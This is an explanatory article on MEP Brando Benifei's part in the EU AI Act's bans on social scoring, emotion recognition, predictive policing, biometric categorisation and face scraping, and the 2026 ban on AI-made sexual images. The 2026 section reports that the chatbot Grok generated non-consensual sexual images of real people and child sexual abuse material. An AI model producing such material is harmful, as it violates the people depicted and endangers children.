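# Brando Benifei on the EU AI Act's bans beyond biometric identification

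## How the AI Act's list of bans grew, and Benifei's part in it

Brando Benifei is an Italian politician from the centre-left Democratic Party and the Socialists and Democrats group in the European Parliament, where he has sat since 2014. He was one of Parliament's two rapporteurs for the EU AI Act, the law that governs AI systems sold or used in the European Union. A rapporteur drafts Parliament's position on a law and then negotiates for it. The AI Act had two because two committees shared the work. Benifei came from the committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection, and Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, came from the one on Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs.

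The Act sorts uses of AI by risk, and Article 5 lists the practices it prohibits. High-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, are one level down and are legal if they meet duties on risk management, documentation and human oversight. Breaking an Article 5 ban can bring a fine of up to EUR 35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, compared with EUR 15 million or 3% for breaching the high-risk duties. Each member state decides how far regulators may fine its own public bodies, which could weaken the bans that apply mainly to police.

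Most of the public argument about Article 5 concerned remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance with tools such as live facial recognition. Benifei also sought bans in five other areas that drew less attention:

- Social scoring: rating people by their behaviour or personal traits so that others treat them worse in unrelated settings, or out of proportion to what they did.
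- Emotion recognition: inferring a person's emotions or intentions from biometric data such as face, voice or posture.
- Predictive policing: using software to estimate who will offend, or where crime will occur.
- Biometric categorisation: assigning people to groups, such as a religion or a sexual orientation, from biometric data.
- Untargeted scraping: collecting facial images in bulk from the internet or CCTV, without looking for particular people, to build a recognition database.

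The Act bans only part of what some of these terms cover. It bans emotion recognition, for instance, only at work and in education.

### From four bans to eight

The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed the AI Act in April 2021 with four bans. Two covered manipulation, either through subliminal techniques or by exploiting people made vulnerable by age or disability. The third covered social scoring by public authorities, and the fourth covered live biometric identification by police in public places, with exceptions. Social scoring was the only one of the five practices above on the list, and private companies could still have used it.

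| Date | Step | For / against / abstained | Effect on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposal | – | Four bans |
| 20 April 2022 | Joint draft report by Benifei and Tudorache | – | Adds predictive policing of individuals |
| 11 May 2023 | Vote in the two committees | 84 / 7 / 12 | Adds emotion recognition, biometric categorisation and untargeted scraping |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament adopts its negotiating mandate | 499 / 28 / 93 | Keeps these additions |
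| 8 December 2023 | Deal with the member states | – | All five practices stay, some in narrower form |
| 13 March 2024 | Final vote in Parliament | 523 / 46 / 49 | Eight bans |
| 2 February 2025 | Article 5 starts to apply | – | No change |
| 16 June 2026 | Parliament passes an amending law | 423 / 57 / 174 | Adds sexual images made without consent and child abuse material |

Most of the growth came in the year or so between the joint draft and the committee vote. Benifei and Tudorache's 161-page *Draft report on the proposal for a regulation of the European Parliament* (2022) added only one ban. When the committees debated the draft on 11 May 2022, Agence Europe's headline, *Artificial intelligence, Tudorache-Benifei report extends list of systems qualified as ‘high risk’*, accurately focused on regulated uses. At that stage, the two men jointly proposed putting conditions on most dangerous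 uses rather than banning them. The draft contained only what both would sign, and Benifei himself wanted considerably more bans.

### Benifei's own amendments of June 2022

Once a draft report is out, members, including the rapporteur, may table amendments to the law. Parltrack, a site that sorts Parliament's records by member, lists 254 amendments under Benifei's name on its page *Activities of Brando BENIFEI related to 2021/0106(COD)*. His amendments to Article 5 cover all five practices, mostly more broadly than the final law does.

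Benifei extended the social scoring ban to private actors and seems to have removed the test of unrelated or disproportionate treatment. His version of the predictive policing ban covered forecasts about places as well as people. He wanted to keep emotion recognition, polygraphs and similar tools off the market everywhere. He also wanted to ban biometric categorisation by any sensitive or protected trait, and the building of biometric databases by scraping social media or CCTV footage. The joint draft had not banned emotion recognition, biometric categorisation or scraping, but by May 2023 the committees' text included bans on all three.

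Other requests got nowhere as bans. The same set contains prohibitions on:

- police use of private facial recognition databases;
- AI that automates court rulings or similarly intrusive binding decisions by the state;
- the processing of brain data to read or influence someone's thoughts against their will;
- risk profiling of migrants by border and asylum authorities;
- forecasts of people's movements that serve to stop them crossing a border;
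- AI that helps officials examine asylum, visa and residence applications.

None of these became a separate prohibition. The final Act instead lists risk profiling of migrants, help with asylum decisions and tools that assist judges as high-risk uses. Benifei also proposed a personal right not to be subject to a prohibited system. The Act gives people a right to complain to a regulator, which is weaker because the regulator decides how to respond.

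Benifei had more success with one of the Commission's original bans. The 2021 text on manipulation covered only subliminal techniques used "in order to" distort a person's behaviour. His amendment would have covered any technique that had that effect or was likely to. The technique would also have had to impair the person's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead to a choice they would not otherwise have made. The Act covers effect as well as purpose, and its wording about informed decisions is very close to his. That phrase comes from EU consumer law, where any drafter could have found it, so the similarity is weaker evidence of his authorship than it seems.

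It is unclear who wrote any of these amendments. Parltrack records that Benifei signed them but not who signed with him, and members of a political group often table amendments together. His list includes two differently worded recitals (the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law) against predictive policing, with the same number, and two against reading emotions from faces, most likely because he signed more than one package of amendments. He and Tudorache did not sign all the same amendments, since amendment 311, the first on Tudorache's Parltrack page, is missing from Benifei's. The amendments are good evidence of what Benifei was willing to demand in mid-2022, but they can't show that he thought of it first.

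### The speech of 13 June 2023

*Report on the proposal for a regulation of the European Parliament* (Benifei and Tudorache, 2023) brought the committees' text to the full Parliament. Benifei made his general case for it the day before the vote. According to the verbatim record of the debate, *Législation sur l’intelligence artificielle (débat)* (European Parliament, 2023), he spoke first, in Italian, and began with the warnings then in the news about AI wiping out humanity. He said these warnings often came from the same big technology companies that had built the systems. Europe, he said, had meanwhile been working on a concrete response to risks that already exist, "non quelli futuribili" (not the ones that might come some day).

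Most of the new bans fit that description. By 2023 companies had already scraped faces from the web, and police forces had tried out crime-prediction software. Social scoring fits it less well. Benifei did not mention it in this speech, but in the next one Tudorache described it, along with mass surveillance and predictive policing, as "what China does, not us". By that account, Europe was banning social scoring partly to keep it out.

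Benifei mentioned the longer list of bans in one clause of his speech, near the end of a long series of improvements that also included a right to a judicial remedy and a duty to discuss workplace AI with trade unions. He named predictive policing, biometric categorisation, the indiscriminate collection of facial images from the web, and emotion recognition "in some contexts". This was a retreat from his own amendment a year earlier, which had covered emotion recognition in every context. He gave no separate reason for any of the four bans, but justified the whole text by saying that human beings and their fundamental rights had to stay at the centre of it.

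Benifei made his firmest factual claims straight after this list. He said that "these cameras" have no proven benefit for public safety, while the risks of abuse, discrimination and inaccuracy are proven, above all for women, non-white people and children. He was referring to cameras that carry out biometric recognition in public spaces, the last item in his list. He did not claim comparable evidence about scraping, emotion recognition or crime prediction, so quoting the passage in support of those bans misrepresents his argument.

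Benifei's next sentence is less specific. He said "these technologies" put the democratic stability of European countries at risk, and he promised to fight the Council over the coming months to defend "this approach". He could have meant only the cameras, but the promise reads more naturally as covering the wider list too. If so, the defence of democracy is the closest the speech comes to a shared argument for the new bans. That argument is broad, and it explains why a state should not sort its citizens by religion much better than it explains why an employer should not scan a call-centre worker's voice for anger.

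Margrethe Vestager, then the Commission's executive vice-president, said in the same debate that Parliament had found a compromise among 3,300 amendments. With so many amendments, it is risky to attribute any clause to a single member.

### The split of December 2023 and the national security exemption

In June, Benifei had said he expected opposition from some interior ministers, including Italy's Matteo Piantedosi, whose words he called worrying. The Council, where member states' governments agree laws with Parliament, had settled its position in December 2022. Its text extended the social scoring ban to private companies but contained none of the other four bans, and it added a broad exemption for national security.

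The two sides met in trilogues, the closed negotiations between Parliament, Council and Commission. The last round ran over three days and ended with a deal on 8 December 2023. Police powers were among the hardest points and divided Parliament's own team. The press reported that Benifei opposed the Council's demands, while his fellow negotiator Tudorache and the leader of his own Socialist group supported them for a time. Trilogues leave no public minutes, so these reports can't be checked against an official record. Tudorache's reported support is more surprising than the group leader's, because he represented the Civil Liberties Committee and had said in the June debate, "We don't want predictive policing in the European Union, full stop."

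The final text is a compromise that Parliament made while its negotiators reportedly disagreed about how much to give up. A ban that came out narrower than the mandate therefore does not by itself show that Benifei had changed his mind.

One concession limits every ban. The Commission's proposal had exempted only AI systems developed or used exclusively for military purposes. Benifei's amendments of 2022 would have narrowed that exemption by bringing "dual-use" items (goods with both civilian and military uses) back under the Act. The final law instead widened it to cover systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever type of body sells or uses them. An intelligence service, or a private contractor working for it, could therefore sort people by presumed religion from their faces or build a database of scraped portraits for these purposes without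 breaking Article 5. Other laws, on data protection or human rights, might still prohibit this.

Because of the word "exclusively", the Act and its bans still apply if a police force borrows the intelligence service's tool for ordinary criminal investigations. The EU treaties leave national security to each member state and do not define it, so in practice the exemption may well be broader in some countries than in others.

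### The 2026 amendment

Alongside a dozen proposed prohibitions, Benifei's 2022 amendments included a recital acknowledging that nobody could compile an exhaustive list of AI uses to prohibit, because the technology moved too fast. The Act allows for this by requiring the Commission to review the Article 5 list every year. The Commission missed its first deadline, in August 2025, according to MLex's *EU lawmakers call for banning AI-generated nudity apps under AI Act* (2026).

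By January 2026, when that article appeared, Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, had been generating sexual images of real people without their consent, as well as child sexual abuse material, and 57 members of Parliament from several parties had asked the Commission for a ban. The ban could be added to the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law the Commission had proposed in November 2025 to simplify and delay parts of the AI Act. This time the rapporteurs were Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, and Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal, rather than Benifei.

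The European Parliament's *Amendementen 171* (2026), a collection of members' proposals from February, lists Benifei as the first of thirteen signatories to an amendment proposing two new bans. The first covered AI that produces or alters images, audio or video to show a person naked or in explicit sexual acts without their consent, or in a way that materially facilitates sexual exploitation or abuse. The second, more ambitious ban covered AI that depicts serious crimes against life or physical integrity, such as murder or terrorism, or gives operational help in committing them. This second ban, which is not in the law, might have applied to a tool for writing crime fiction because of the word "depicts".

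The first is now law in substance, but Benifei can't claim much of the credit. The same collection holds similar proposals from the Greens, The Left, McNamara's liberals and others, and Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push* names McNamara as the driving force. Euronews (2026) linked the measure partly to fake intimate images of the Italian prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, that circulated in early May 2026. Those images may have added pressure, but calls for the ban had begun months earlier.

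The adopted version is also more lenient toward software makers than Benifei's draft, which had no exception for safeguards. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a company may not sell a system intended to make such material. It also may not sell a general tool that can foreseeably and repeatably produce the material without significant technical modification, unless the tool has reasonable safeguards against it. Users break the ban only if they use the system to make such material. The new prohibition took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

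The amending law inserts two new points into Article 5, one for sexual images without consent and one for child abuse material, plus two paragraphs that apply only to those points. It does not reword any of the five older bans. It also postpones the duties on stand-alone high-risk systems by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a press release on the final vote. Those duties were meant to apply where the bans do not. A crime-prediction or emotion-recognition tool that falls just outside a ban usually counts as high-risk, but its maker and users will not have to meet the high-risk duties until that date.

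## Predictive policing

Benifei set out his objections to predictive policing in October 2021, half a year before the joint draft report. Parliament was debating a non-binding report by Petar Vitanov, a Bulgarian Socialist, on the use of AI by police and courts, and Benifei spoke for their group. He said that crime-forecasting techniques carry a very serious risk of discrimination, lack evidence of accuracy, and undermine the presumption of innocence, one of the foundations of a democratic legal order.

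He said this in the European Parliament's plenary sitting of 4 October 2021, during the debate on Vitanov's report, as the Parliament's *Verbatim report of proceedings* (2021) shows. Computer Weekly's *MEPs approve report opposing certain uses of AI by police* also places the remark in plenary, as does *MEPs approve report opposing predictive AI and calling for ban on judicial*, by the criminal justice campaign group Fair Trials. A later Fair Trials article, *EU Parliament votes for landmark ban on “discriminatory and unjust” predictive policing*, mistakenly places it in a debate of the Civil Liberties Committee.

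In Fair Trials' English version, Benifei said that no dataset would be enough to justify such systems. In the Italian original, he told Parliament that neither human supervision nor error-free data would be enough, even where the decisions were reversible. The AI Act relies heavily on human oversight to make high-risk tools acceptable, so his position was more radical than the English quotations suggest.

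He was less clear about the remedy. Right after this passage, he complained that the Commission would let makers of such systems assess their own compliance before selling them. Self-assessment only matters if the systems stay on the market, so in 2021 he may have been keeping stricter regulation as a fallback.

Some members rejected his premise. Eugen Jurzyca, a Slovak conservative, wanted an honest comparison of human and algorithmic decisions and thought lawmakers should then choose whichever worked better. He cited New Jersey's reform of pre-trial detention as a case where AI had made criminal justice fairer and more effective. Ylva Johansson, the commissioner for home affairs, preferred to regulate police profiling tools as high-risk and leave the final decision to a human.

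Jurzyca's challenge is a good reply to the point about accuracy, because a ban based on missing evidence should be lifted once someone supplies that evidence. It is a weaker reply on discrimination, since a tool can be more accurate than police officers on average and still make more mistakes about one ethnic group. It also doesn't address the presumption of innocence. Vitanov made that argument most directly in the same debate, saying that these systems lead to people being punished before they have committed the act.

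Even so, the principle does not fit predictive policing well. In its strict legal sense, it protects people accused of a past offence, and judges already weigh the risk of reoffending when they decide on bail or parole. The principle works best as an argument against tools that single out people whom nobody suspects of an offence. It gives little reason to ban maps of likely burglaries, because they do not single out individuals.

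Parliament had opposed some location-based prediction before Benifei and Tudorache wrote their draft. In an earlier resolution, it opposed police predictions about individuals or groups based on data such as past behaviour, group membership or location. The centre-right European People's Party tried to replace the resolution's opposition to predictive policing with a call for "the utmost caution". Parliament rejected the change and adopted the resolution by 377 votes to 248, with 62 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence in criminal law and its use by the police* (2021).

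### The four versions of the ban

Three tools that a police force might buy best illustrate the differences between the later texts. The first is a map that ranks a city's neighbourhoods by expected burglaries, using past crime reports. The second scores a named person's risk of reoffending based on age, address, debts and family. The third helps a detective weigh the evidence against a robbery suspect by comparing phone and bank records with the facts of the case.

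| Tool | Draft report, April 2022 | Parliament's mandate, June 2023 | Council's trilogue text, December 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood map | Legal | Unclear, probably legal | Legal | Legal |
| Reoffending score from a personal profile | Banned | Banned | Legal in nearly all cases | Banned |
| Evidence tool | Legal | Legal | Legal | Legal, under an express exception |

Benifei and Tudorache's draft prohibited "individual risk assessments" of whether someone would offend or reoffend, and predictions of an offence, if these were based on profiling, personality traits or past criminal behaviour. The Commission had used nearly the same phrases in 2021 to describe tools it considered high-risk, and the rapporteurs moved these tools to the list of bans.

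Their stated reasons were human dignity, the presumption of innocence and a particular risk of discrimination. They left out accuracy, which Benifei had raised in 2021. He may have dropped it to agree on a joint text with Tudorache, who had said in the 2021 debate that Europe should invest in the technology until it was good enough to serve European values. Someone who thinks that will see inaccuracy as a reason to improve the software rather than ban it. Of the three stated reasons, the two men's explanatory statement mentions only the presumption of innocence.

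A year later, Parliament's mandate (European Parliament, 2024) dropped the word "individual" and extended the ban to assessments of groups. It also added administrative offences, and its recital listed fraud-prediction systems. These additions might have covered a benefits agency's software for scoring claimants, although the recital mentioned only law enforcement authorities and those acting for them.

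The mandate also added location, but only as "the person's location", one more fact about somebody whose risk the software assesses. A map that counts burglaries per street does not assess a person. A lawyer could have argued that ranking a neighbourhood amounts to assessing its residents as a group, and a map that used data about who lives there would have been harder to defend. Benifei's own 2022 amendment had covered places directly, so Parliament's position on maps was already weaker than his.

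The Council's text was far narrower. Henning, in *Die Wunschliste der Mitgliedstaaten*, published the list of changes that the governments demanded in the final trilogue. Their version prohibited only the use of AI to place somebody under criminal investigation, and only if all of these conditions held:

- the AI system's prediction, made with personal data, was the sole basis for the investigation;
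- police had no reasonable suspicion based on objective and verifiable facts;
- nobody had made a meaningful human assessment of the prediction.

Under this ban, an officer could still have used a reoffending score to open an investigation after properly reviewing it, or used the score for anything short of an investigation, such as regular visits to someone's home. Companies could still have sold the software. The same document kept reoffending scores and profile-based crime predictions on the high-risk list, where the Commission had put them. The ban would probably have changed very little, because a police force would be unlikely to admit that it had opened an investigation on a computer's output alone, with no suspicion and no human review.

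Article 5(1)(d) of the final Act combines parts of Parliament's and the Council's positions. As Parliament wanted, it covers both the sale and use of AI that assesses the risk of a person committing a criminal offence, whether or not an investigation follows. But it applies only if the assessment is based solely on profiling the person or on assessing their personality traits and characteristics. The word "solely" came from the Council, though the Council had applied it to the decision to investigate. The ban no longer includes groups, location, administrative offences or past criminal behaviour.

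The Act keeps the Council's phrase "objective and verifiable facts" in an exception. Police may use AI to support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime if that assessment is already based on such facts, directly linked to criminal activity.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* describe the ban similarly narrowly, as covering predictions that a person will commit offences based solely on profiling or personality traits. They explain profiling through a 2023 ruling of the EU's Court of Justice on SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. The court held that a credit score involves profiling, since it places a person in a group with comparable characteristics and assumes that they will behave as others in the group have. A reoffending score built from age, address, debts and family works the same way, so the final Act bans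 it. The ban does not cover the map, which profiles nobody, or the evidence tool, which falls under the exception because it starts from facts about a robbery.

Small changes to the tools alter these results. Suppose the reoffending score also counts previous convictions, as police would surely want. The draft and the mandate would still have banned it, because both named past criminal behaviour as a ground. Under the final Act, its maker can argue that the score no longer rests solely on a profile, and can point out that the high-risk list includes tools for assessing past criminal behaviour. A regulator could answer that convictions are also part of the profile.

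The guidelines can't settle this because they are not binding. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, calls for a case-by-case assessment in *Prohibited practices*, so the courts may have to decide. If the maker is right, the score will be subject to the high-risk duties, but only from December 2027.

The draft and the mandate might have banned the evidence tool too if it raised its estimate of guilt because the suspect had robbed people before. Both covered predictions of an "actual" offence from past criminal behaviour, even though detectives have long looked at suspects' records. The final exception makes such a tool much safer to use, so the narrower law is arguably better on this point than what Parliament wanted.

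### The governments' case

The member states argued for their version in private meetings of their ambassadors in Brussels. Investigate Europe, a team of journalists, obtained more than 100 documents from these meetings. In October 2023 Spain's ambassador called predictive policing "an important tool for the effective work of law enforcement". Spain, which held the Council's presidency at the time, and the Netherlands were the only EU countries to admit using such algorithms. A month later Ireland, the Czech Republic and Finland spoke against a complete ban.

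The quoted remarks assert a need but give no figures on crimes solved or prevented, so they do not answer Benifei's complaint about missing evidence. The supporters of police AI gave more detail in the 2021 debate, but much of it concerned other tools. Johansson described one German state where police had seized 3,000 terabytes of data in child abuse investigations in a single year, enough to occupy one officer for more than 2,000 years. Her example strongly supports using software to search evidence, which none of the four texts set out to ban, but it does not support scoring people who are not under investigation. Jurzyca's New Jersey example was more relevant, but it concerned people already charged with a crime.

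According to an official who was present, the negotiators reached the prohibitions at six in the morning, after a night of talks. Under the final text, human oversight does not make a predictive policing score legal if the score rests solely on a profile, because the exception requires facts that already link the person to a crime. Investigate Europe's summary that the text permits these systems as long as humans oversee them is therefore too broad. On this point, the Act is fairly close to Benifei's 2021 claim that human supervision would not be enough.

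### The objection about places

The best-known criticism of the ban dates from the first draft. In Computer Weekly's *EU lawmakers propose limited ban on predictive policing systems*, from April 2022, Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, called the proposal a landmark but objected that it left out systems that profile neighbourhoods, which can expose poor and racialised communities to more discriminatory policing. Griff Ferris of Fair Trials made the same complaint and asked MEPs to extend the ban to systems that profile places. The two organisations and 43 others had called for a ban on predictive policing that March.

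Their concern is partly about the data. Police records show where officers recorded crime, which depends partly on where they patrolled. Software that learns from these records can send officers back to the same streets, where they record more offences, and the new records seem to confirm the forecast. If most residents there are poor or belong to a minority, they face more stops and searches, even though no software has assessed any of them individually.

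The loop should be weaker for burglary, which victims usually report, than for drug possession, which police mostly discover by searching people. The objection is therefore a better argument for banning some maps than for banning all of them. A blanket ban would also stop the police from using a burglary map to decide where to offer free window locks.

Two of the three reasons Benifei gave in 2021 for a ban also apply to forecasts about places, which can be discriminatory or inaccurate. The third, the presumption of innocence, barely applies, but he and Tudorache relied on it most when they wrote the draft. A ban based on the risk of discrimination would have had more reason to include forecasts about places.

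Fair Trials' *Partial ban on ‘predictive’ policing and crime prediction systems included in final* called the December 2023 deal "significantly weaker" than Parliament's version and noted that police forces across Europe widely use the geographic systems it leaves out. These systems may be even less regulated than Fair Trials feared. The Act's high-risk entries for crime prediction concern the assessment or profiling of people, so a map made purely from crime reports probably escapes the high-risk duties as well as the ban.

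Statewatch's *Police racism and criminalisation across Europe increasingly fuelled by digital 'prediction'* (2025) announced research showing that European police were still forecasting crime and profiling people "despite the EU's apparent ban". Wahl's *Comparative Report Calls for Ban on "Predictive Policing" Systems* (2025) summarises the findings, which come from Belgium, France, Germany and Spain and separate location-focused from person-focused systems. The ban doesn't cover location-focused systems, so their use is not evidence that police are breaking the law. A person-focused system could be illegal, but only if it relies solely on a profile.

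### "Predictive justice" in Italy

Benifei described the ban in much broader terms after the Act passed. In *Benifei*, an interview published by the news site Eunews two days after Parliament's final vote, Baccini (2024) asked him whether the Italian government might still pursue biometric recognition in public places. Benifei answered that it could try but would fail. He said that six months after the Act came into force, live biometric cameras would be illegal outside very limited cases and "even predictive justice will be banned". He added that interior minister Matteo Piantedosi had begun experiments with all these things and that "they will have to stop".

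Benifei was right about the timing, but the rest of his claim is too strong. "Predictive justice" normally means software that forecasts court rulings or helps judges reach them, and the Act permits tools that assist judges as high-risk systems. In 2022 Benifei had proposed a ban on automated court rulings but failed to secure it. He most likely meant predictive policing, since he was talking about the interior ministry and the Eunews text is a translation from Italian.

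Even on that reading, Benifei left out the limits of the ban on prediction, though he mentioned the exceptions for cameras in the same sentence. Italian trials of software that forecasts where robberies will happen, or that helps detectives link a known suspect to a series of crimes, could have continued after February 2025. Only a trial that scored people solely on their profiles would have had to stop, and Benifei did not say what the ministry's experiments involved.

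He also said that Italy was among the governments that had resisted the Act most. Investigate Europe's documents support this on facial recognition, which Italy wanted police to be able to use for more crimes, and on the national security exemption. Italy is not among the countries the journalists name on predictive policing.

An Italian reader of the interview would have come away believing that the Act had ended predictive policing. Politicians simplify when they sum up a new law in a short answer, and Benifei had an obvious interest in presenting the result as a defeat for Piantedosi. He could have used his February 2026 amendment to Article 5 to ask for the broader ban he had once wanted, but it proposed the two new bans on AI-generated content and left the wording on crime prediction unchanged.

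### Enforcement so far

Regulators have been able to enforce the bans since 2 August 2025, six months after the bans began to apply. About half a year later, Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any action over a prohibited practice. Denmark's digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, has since completed its first inspections, according to its *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026), but it inspected companies, including telemarketing firms, rather than police.

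The ban is harder to enforce against police because people whom software has marked as likely offenders may never find out, and so never complain.

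## Emotion recognition and social scoring

Benifei criticised emotion recognition at work in 2021, soon after the Commission proposed the AI Act. *Artificial Intelligence and social rights*, his article for the Progressive Post, discusses software that assesses workers' moods while they make calls. He objected that its makers could assess their own compliance and attach the CE mark, the EU's sign that a product meets its rules, without any outside check. Overburdened regulators, he argued, would then discover violations only after the damage was done. He thought regulating such an invasive practice so loosely could be "very dangerous", but he asked for stricter checks and did not propose a ban.

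The Commission's text was less strict than he suggested. According to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, the high-risk list named emotion recognition only for police, border and asylum authorities. An employer's tool could still count as high-risk under a general entry on monitoring staff, which did not mention emotions. For most other uses, such as reading shoppers' faces, the only specific duty was to tell people about the system. Marda and Jakubowska, of the campaign groups ARTICLE 19 and EDRi, objected that the proposal treated the technology as mostly "low" risk.

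Parliament ended up between the joint draft of 2022, which added no ban, and Benifei's own amendments, which covered every setting.

### The scientific doubts

The European Parliament's mandate of June 2023 prohibited AI that infers people's emotions in four settings: law enforcement, border management, workplaces and education. The recital behind the ban concerns software that works from facial expressions, movements, pulse or voice, and lists three weaknesses:

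- Limited reliability: people do not express an emotion through one common set of movements, so an angry employee may not scowl.
- Lack of specificity: an expression does not belong to one emotion, so an employee who scowls may just be concentrating.
- Limited generalisability: the software takes too little account of culture and context, so a system that works on one group of people may fail on another.

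The software has these weaknesses whoever uses it. A scowl is as hard to interpret on a shop's customer as on an employee. Parliament chose the four settings because it saw major risks of abuse there, so the ban was based on a judgement about power as well as on the science.

A purely scientific objection would also lose force if the software improved. Marda and Jakubowska's more durable objection is that people cannot disprove what the software reports about them. An employee can't show that she felt calm during a call the way she can show that she met her sales targets. They argued that this worsens existing inequalities between employers and employees, police and individuals, and border authorities and migrants.

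Recital 44 of the final Act keeps the three scientific weaknesses and adds the imbalance of power at work and in education. That imbalance helps explain why the ban covers those two settings, but not why it leaves out the other two, since a migrant at a border post usually has less power than an employee, who can resign.

### How police and border guards escaped the ban

In *Plénière au Parlement : Brando Benifei*, L'Hostis (2023) interviewed Benifei for the radio station Euradio three days after Parliament adopted its mandate. Benifei expected tough negotiations over the bans because governments wanted live biometric cameras and emotion recognition for security. "We don't think this will increase security," he said. He gave no evidence, but scientific doubts about emotion recognition support his view of that technology, since a tool that can't tell a nervous traveller from a dishonest one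 is of little use to a border guard.

Some governments had resisted EU rules on police AI from early on. *Remote Biometric Identification and Emotion Recognition in the Context of Law Enforcement*, by Papakonstantinou and Zarkadoulas, describes concern among police about a single law for all sectors, which led some member states to argue for a separate one on police AI. The minutes that Investigate Europe obtained show the same reluctance on 29 November 2023, days before the last trilogue. Denmark's ambassador wanted any ban to be proportionate and limited to cases where people might face discrimination. The Dutch, Portuguese and Slovak ambassadors criticised extending the prohibitions to law enforcement.

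Denmark's condition arguably favours Parliament. If expressions vary between cultures, the software will probably misread some ethnic groups more often than others, and border guards deal with people from all over the world.

According to the website of Patrick Breyer, a German Pirate Party MEP, Benifei and nine other MEPs hosted an event with 20 campaign groups during the trilogues. Speakers wanted the bans to cover emotion categorisation and polygraphs. The event ended with commitments to reject any deal without a ban on biometric mass surveillance, a term that may or may not cover emotion recognition.

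In its list of demands for the final trilogue, which Henning published, the Council accepted a ban on emotion recognition at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Article 5(1)(f) of the Act is almost identical. The main difference is that the Council would have banned only the use of these systems, whereas the Act also bans selling them or putting them into service for this purpose. The Act classifies other emotion recognition, including by police and border guards, as high-risk. Parliament therefore won a ban that neither the Commission nor the Council had wanted at first, but gave up two of the four settings it had wanted the ban to cover.

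### Benifei's case for workers

Benifei's political group, the S&D, first promoted the ban on emotion recognition mostly as a limit on public authorities. Its statement on the June 2023 vote, *Under S&D leadership, Europe paves the way towards human-centric Artificial Intelligence*, gave border management, law enforcement and education as examples of where the ban would apply. That passage did not mention workplaces, and negotiators removed two of the three areas from the ban during the trilogues.

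After the deal, Benifei presented what was left of the emotion recognition ban as a protection for workers. In his March 2024 interview with Baccini, he listed the ban among the Act's "important rules for workers", together with the high-risk classification of workplace AI and a duty to tell workers about it. This emphasis was convenient for a negotiator who had just lost the police and border parts of the ban, but workers' moods had already concerned him in 2021.

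He told Baccini that Parliament had added all of these rules to the original text. He was right about the ban but wrong about the high-risk classification. The Commission's proposal already listed AI that monitors and evaluates workers as high-risk, as Benifei had written in 2021. He also said that all workers would have to know when an AI system was in use at their workplace, but the Act requires employers to tell them only about high-risk systems.

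According to the S&D Group, Parliament's text obliged companies to involve trade unions, with a view to reaching an agreement, before they used AI at work. The final Act requires employers only to inform workers and their representatives. In the Baccini interview, Benifei proposed a directive on AI at work that would restore some of what Parliament had wanted. He mentioned stricter duties to involve unions and employers' organisations in bargaining, as well as safety and mandatory training.

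Benifei argued for a separate law because the EU does not have full powers over labour matters. This is a fair point, because the treaties let the EU set minimum standards on working conditions through directives, which each member state then writes into its own law. In an interview with the consultancy Publyon before the 2024 European elections, he traced the idea to a 2022 report by Parliament's special committee on AI. He expected the Commission to take it up in the first half of its next term, or by about mid-2027. As he described it, the directive would not widen the ban on emotion recognition and would mainly affect AI that remains legal at work.

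In the same interview, Benifei defended self-assessment as a way to spare businesses too much bureaucracy, although he had attacked it in 2021. By then the ban had dealt with the call-centre software. But his 2021 complaint also covered tools for allocating social benefits, which remain legal and whose makers still assess themselves.

By 2025 Benifei was more concerned with enforcement. Mukherjee reported for The American Bazaar that, on the podcast *Regulating AI*, he named emotion recognition "in workplaces and in study places" among the first challenges, alongside biometric cameras and subliminal manipulation. He also stressed that the responsible bodies need the means to act.

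Emotion recognition at work should be easier to police than crime prediction. A call-centre worker who sees on-screen prompts to sound warmer knows the software exists, though a job applicant on a video call may not. The regulator may also know the setting well. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, a bill that Ireland published in February 2026 would have the Workplace Relations Commission, which handles employment disputes, enforce the ban.

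### Where the ban stops

The Act bans a coach company, for example, from using software that flags irritation in the voices of its call-centre staff. According to Wolters Kluwer, the Commission's guidelines apply the ban from recruitment to dismissal, in physical and virtual workplaces. Calling the software a wellness programme would not exempt it, because the guidelines do not accept general monitoring of stress, burnout or depression as a medical reason.

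The company may use the same software on its customers because they are not workers and the ban does not protect them, although the system is high-risk. It must ensure that the software does not also pick up the emotions of staff, which may be difficult when staff and customers are on the same call. Shortly before the guidelines came out, Investigate Europe reported that companies could no longer track customers in shops to analyse their buying intentions, but the ban described in the guidelines is narrower.

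A camera on each coach monitors the driver for signs of fatigue. The Act classes fatigue as a physical state, so a camera that detects only fatigue does not count as emotion recognition. The EU's workplace safety agency has published a case study of a similar device, a headband that reads brain waves and warns the wearer about microsleep. If the camera also measured stress, the company would probably need the safety exception. It would then have to consider whether a less invasive method could prevent accidents just as well, and whether it was really monitoring the drivers' productivity.

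At the border, guards question the passengers using a lie detector that analyses their faces. The ban doesn't cover this, because the passengers are neither at work nor in education. The driver is at work, but the guards are not the driver's employer, so the ban probably doesn't cover the driver either. But if the border agency used the same lie detector to choose new guards, it would very probably break the law.

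Biometric Update's *Is the EU AI Act leaving a backdoor for emotion recognition?* reports a similar objection from an anonymous EU civil servant, who wrote in the EUobserver that the Act still allows police and migration authorities to use the technology. The writer's main example was iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded project to develop an AI lie detector. If the software is too unreliable to use in hiring a border guard, it is hard to see why a guard should rely on it to judge a traveller, who may have much more to lose.

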